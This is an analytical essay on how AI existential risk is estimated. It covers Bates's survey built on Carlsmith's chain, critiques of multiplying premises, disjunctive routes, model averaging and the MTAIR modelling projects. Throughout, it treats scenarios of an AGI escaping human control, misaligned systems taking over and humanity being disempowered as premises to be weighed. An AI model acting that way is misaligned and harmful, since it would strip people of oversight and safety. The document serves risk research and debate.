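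Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could be good enough to establish skill at forecasting rare events. In their example, two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and therefore greatly overestimates the probability of the rarest events. They calculate that, with a logarithmic score, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster would score better. The two differ on only one event in a hundred, and chance variation in their scores on the other events hides the difference.

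The example overstates the difficulty because its two forecasters predict different events. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them equally wherever they agree, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough. Roughly 1,000 are enough if every event has a true probability below 1 percent. Researchers could collect that many forecasts of rare events such as equipment failures. The other objection would remain, since skill at predicting such failures might not carry over to AI.

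Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Social pressure can also lower estimates. A participant in the discussion of Bensinger's survey admitted giving unusually low probabilities for advanced AI when talking to people who might find high ones strange. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

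Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters if they had to rely on one group, because trained forecasters have often done better than subject experts. However, the superforecasters did not do better than the experts on the tournament's AI benchmark questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asked whether the policies should help in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about probabilities that nobody can verify.

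A government that refuses to write down a number still has to make such judgments, but it can check whether the disagreement affects its decision. Suppose a program would reduce the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If the program costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1 percent, and both of the tournament's median estimates are above that. If it costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 10 percent, and neither median is high enough. At $100 billion the threshold is 1 percent, and the decision depends on which group the government believes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the current estimates can't justify a program like the $100 billion one to someone who doesn't already trust the forecasters. They are also right that even the lower median could be far too high, in which case the $10 billion program would be a waste too.

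### Which weights we can justify

We can't yet justify weighting people's estimates of an AI catastrophe by their forecasting records, because nobody has shown that better short-term forecasters are better at judging this risk. Weighting by expert status is no safer, since Bates's 14 experts were self-described and he had no test of whether they knew more than the other respondents.

Equal weighting is also a convention, and it applies only to the people who happened to answer, so everyone Bates didn't reach has a weight of zero.

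We can justify correcting answers that contradict a respondent's own overall estimate, provided the respondent agrees they are mistakes. For the remaining extreme answers, reporting the result both with and without them is more honest. In Bates's case, the geometric mean of odds is 1.6 percent with all the answers and about 7 percent without the extreme ones.

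## Simulations with other chains of premises

Bates's respondents could only answer the questions he gave them, however reliable they were. All his simulations use some version of Carlsmith's chain, in which every premise has to be true for a catastrophe to occur. Multiplying the probabilities of many uncertain premises tends to give a low number whatever the premises are about, so the result depends partly on the choice of chain.

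### The effect of length

If six premises have probabilities drawn uniformly from between 10 and 90 percent, their product averages about 1.6 percent, whether the premises are about AI risk or a bank robbery. The table shows how the result changes with the number of premises.

| Number of premises | Mean probability that all are true | Share of runs below 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 2% |
| 4 | 6.3% | About 41% |
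| 6 | 1.6% | About 86% |
| 10 | 0.1% | Over 99% |

Going from four premises to six turns low-risk worlds from a minority into a large majority, although we have learned nothing about the subject.

The length of a chain wouldn't matter if people adjusted their answers to it. Someone who splits a 50 percent premise into two steps should give each step about 71 percent, so that they still multiply to 50 percent. A commenter on Bates's essay expected many survey respondents to stay near 50 percent instead, because anything else feels overconfident, or to forget to assume that the earlier premises are true. If someone gave both steps 50 percent, the split would halve the estimated risk.

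Bates's mean risk was near 10 percent instead of 1.6 because his respondents' answers averaged well above 50 percent.

Bates anticipated the complaint that anyone could make the risk as low as they liked by adding irrelevant premises, such as the universe continuing to exist. A premise that everyone puts close to 100 percent has almost no effect, but each extra question adds another chance of a stray low answer.

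### Bates's four-step chain

To test whether the details of the chain mattered, Bates merged two pairs of steps, which left four. He reasoned that an AGI that disempowers humanity might almost inevitably cause an existential catastrophe, and that any AGI people use for real tasks might automatically gain access to powerful resources.

Very low risks became somewhat less common, and results around one in a million disappeared because a run could no longer contain six low draws. The geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Bates concluded that adjusting the details of Carlsmith's chain makes little difference.

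This test of the effect of length is weaker than it looks, because the respondents had still answered six questions. Bates's description implies that he multiplied each person's answers to the merged questions, so someone who gave 90 percent to one and 10 percent to the other now had a single answer of 9 percent. This keeps some of each person's answers together. The geometric mean of odds was also bound to stay almost the same, because it hardly depends on who gave which answer. To test the effect of length, Bates would have had to ask a new group of people four questions.

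*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from a project that builds software models of the arguments, suggests an even shorter chain, because a longer one is more likely to leave out other ways a catastrophe could happen. The three steps are when developers will build AGI, how hard alignment is, and how likely a misaligned system is to take over.

### Several routes to a catastrophe

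Writers on AI risk call an outcome conjunctive if several things must all happen to produce it, and disjunctive if any one of several things is enough. Commenters objected that Bates had treated a largely disjunctive risk as conjunctive. One argued that easy alignment wouldn't make us safe, because in a big world somebody would try a different design out of curiosity or follow a bad idea.

A single step can also happen in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If three such advantages each have an independent 40 percent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one is enough is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent. Someone who considers only one advantage would give the step a probability of 40 percent, which is far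 too low.

The same calculation applies to complete routes to a catastrophe. If route i has a risk of rᵢ and the routes are independent, we avoid a catastrophe only if every route fails to produce one. The overall risk is therefore

P(catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

For three routes with risks of 10, 5 and 3 percent, this is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 17.1 percent.

If there are three independent routes, each with the same risk distribution as Bates's simulation, the mean risk rises from 9.65 percent to about 26 percent. The share of runs with a risk below 3 percent falls from 51 percent to at most 13 percent (0.51³), because the combined risk can be that low only if all three separate risks are.

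Real routes are unlikely to be independent. If the routes with risks of 10, 5 and 3 percent could never occur together, the total risk would be 18 percent. If the two less likely routes occurred only when the most likely one did, the total would be 10 percent. A single policy can also affect several routes. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to advanced AI may help in some scenarios but could worsen others in which a few people gain too much power. A restriction that lowered one risk from 10 to 5 percent and raised another from 5 to 10 percent would leave the total unchanged.

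Bates replied that a model with more routes could even lower the risk he was estimating, since he was asking only about AI that escapes human control. If the additional routes made deliberate misuse easier, for example, some catastrophes would move out of his category. This is possible, but moving them to another category would not reduce the total risk.

### A chain of conditions for safety

Some people think we should list what has to go right instead of what has to go wrong. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that AGI causes ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He argues that to avoid ruin, people must solve technical alignment, the organizations involved must function well enough to handle AGI safely, and the world must deploy it in a way that prevents global destruction. He doesn't give a probability for each condition.

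We can apply Bates's method to such a list by supposing that safety requires six conditions and again drawing each probability uniformly between 10 and 90 percent. The mean chance of safety is 1.6 percent, so the mean risk is 98.4 percent. In about 86 percent of runs, the chance of safety is below 3 percent. Someone who reasoned as Bates did would conclude that we probably live in a world that is almost certain to end badly.

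This reversal requires a different claim about the world, not just different wording. Replacing "humans lose control" with "humans keep control" and subtracting the original probability from 100 percent changes nothing, because the catastrophe would still be prevented if any one of Carlsmith's premises were false. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* implies that such rewording is harmless only for point estimates, but the rewording also leaves the whole risk distribution unchanged. In Carlsmith's chain, making alignment easy is enough to prevent the catastrophe, whereas in Soares's list, people could solve alignment and still fail because an organization mishandles the result.

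The symmetry proves that a large share of results near zero can come from multiplication alone, so that share isn't evidence that AI is safe. It doesn't prove that the two lists describe AI equally well, or that the real risk is somewhere in the middle. We need separate reasons to believe that the chain has the right form.

According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a list of conditions for safety may be too demanding because people survived earlier threats without a complete plan. But such a list may suit AI better if many developers can build dangerous systems and any one of them could cause a catastrophe. Bates's chain leaves out this scenario because it assumes a single AGI, though Soares's list may miss unforeseen ways of surviving without a complete plan.

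### Averaging the results of several models

Bates told critics of his chain that it was wrong to call a conjunctive model biased, since its form is a claim about reality that may be true or false. He asked people who disagreed with the model to publish their own, with probabilities, so that others could examine it. He had used only Carlsmith's chain because his search had found no other with numbers.

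That justifies starting with Carlsmith's chain, but the lack of a published alternative doesn't make the chain more likely to be correct. One commenter suggested that alternatives are rare because they are hard to build. The scenarios overlap, so a modeler can't treat them as independent, and it isn't clear how to estimate all the conditional probabilities that connect them.

Another commenter proposed writing several models, asking people how credible each one is, and running Bates's simulation on all of them. The overall risk would be the average of the models' results, weighted by credibility. The commenter wasn't enthusiastic about this either, but thought it would at least partly cancel the bias of any single model.

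To see how much the weights matter, suppose there are two models. The first gives Bates's mean risk of 9.65 percent, with 51 percent of runs below 3 percent. The second is a chain of conditions for safety that gives a mean risk of 90 percent and has no low-risk worlds.

| Weight on the chain of conditions for safety | Overall risk | Share of low-risk worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.65% | 51% |
| 5% | 13.7% | 48% |
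| 20% | 25.7% | 41% |
| 50% | 49.8% | 26% |

A weight of 2 percent on the second model is enough to eliminate the narrow majority of low-risk worlds, though a third model with a lower risk than Bates's could restore it. His claim about the majority therefore requires near-certainty about the form of the model, which he never claimed to have.

### Bates's follow-up essay

Bates returned to structural uncertainty in an entry for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. He argued that people who model AI risk put too much effort into refining probabilities and too little into deciding how the steps fit together. As an example, he examined the assumption that timing doesn't matter. In Carlsmith's chain, a catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, but in reality someone might solve alignment first.

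He compared the new model to a race between three outcomes:

- An AGI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe by way of Carlsmith's steps.
- Researchers find a solution to alignment that removes the risk completely.
- Something else ends the race, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government or the deliberate misuse of AI.

Bates took the probabilities of the steps and the dates of AGI, alignment and catastrophe from his 2022 survey. He assumed AGI would arrive before 2070 and used published estimates for the risks of some other catastrophes. To isolate the effect of timing, he fixed the probability of each step at the arithmetic mean of the answers. He then simulated the race thousands of times, drawing the timings at random from the survey.

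The median respondent expected a catastrophe between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates calculated it, and a solution to alignment in 2060. A model that used only these median dates would always put the solution a few years too late. When the dates vary, the solution sometimes arrives in time, and the risk of a catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

The starting figure is close to the arithmetic mean from his first essay, not to the 1.6 percent he had called his best estimate. He says that fixing the probabilities at their means does not change the result. This is the theorem on means that his critics had used against him.

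Moving the arrival of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on alignment. Bates calculated that each year of delay would add about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but he didn't trust the model enough to rely on that figure.

Bates acknowledges that other disasters, such as nuclear war, sometimes happen first, so some of the fall from 9.8 to 6.7 percent isn't good news. Some of it may also come from mixing different people's dates. Suppose one person expects a catastrophe in 2040 and a solution in 2050, and another expects them in 2080 and 2090. Both expect the catastrophe first, but if we draw the catastrophe and solution dates separately, a quarter of the combinations pair the 2080 catastrophe with the 2050 solution.

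About 20 percent of the survey responses had alignment being solved strictly before catastrophe. If the model had treated catastrophe as prevented only in those cases, the risk would have fallen to about 7.8 percent. The model may also count some successes twice, because respondents who gave a low probability of disempowerment may already have allowed for alignment being solved in time.

Bates also acknowledges that he treats alignment as a single event, although progress may come in stages, and that he assumes time is the limit, when money or expertise might matter more. He tried another version in which a reliable test for misalignment could persuade governments to ban unsafe systems. This lowered the estimated risk considerably further, but he left it out of his main result because he didn't think he understood alignment well enough. His example supports his point that the form of a model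 can matter as much as its numbers, but the 6.7 percent figure still depends on his assumptions.

### The model Bates was waiting for

In his first essay, Bates expected a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) to settle many of these questions. He thought its numbers would be so much better than his that repeating his survey would waste resources. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes a map of the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI and how they relate. The team based the map on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, a review of the literature and discussions with experts. The software could accept probabilities, and the team aimed to use them for planning and decisions, according to the project's introductory posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*.

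When he wrote his follow-up essay, Bates believed the project had ended after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had financed the Future Fund. But the project did produce probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive model from the project that lets users enter their own estimates or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The model uses a version of Carlsmith's chain rather than the full map.

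When the model drew each premise separately from a distribution fitted to the reviewers' answers, half of the results were below 1 percent. These results describe synthetic forecasters rather than the reviewers, but the article interprets them to mean that an expert would have a 50 percent chance of reaching a figure below 1 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the median risk of 9.15 percent that the article reports among the reviewers.

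The project also tested Bates's argument directly by starting from Carlsmith's estimates and gradually widening the range around each one. The median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, but the mean barely changed. The article argues that being less sure of our beliefs should not make the world safer, and concludes that the apparent fall in risk is an illusion.

Users can combine the chain with broader arguments, such as how often past predictions of catastrophe have been wrong, and choose how much weight to give each. This is a simple form of model averaging. The project planned to add models with a different structure, including one in which safety requires several conditions, but the article includes only Carlsmith's model.

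A comment under the article describes a workshop that shows why progress was slow. The participants noticed that even if alignment is hard, some developers might build aligned systems, which might help defend against misaligned ones. To estimate the chance of large-scale damage, they had to consider worlds with such defenses, worlds where smaller accidents had already prompted a strong response, and worlds where a system became dangerous too quickly for anyone to react. A single premise in Carlsmith's chain covers all of these. They thought his chain leaned toward optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with one that leaned toward pessimism.

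A later project, AMTAIR, tries to partly automate turning written arguments into models. Its background chapter, *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, reviews MTAIR's achievements and shortcomings and again uses Carlsmith's argument as its opening example.
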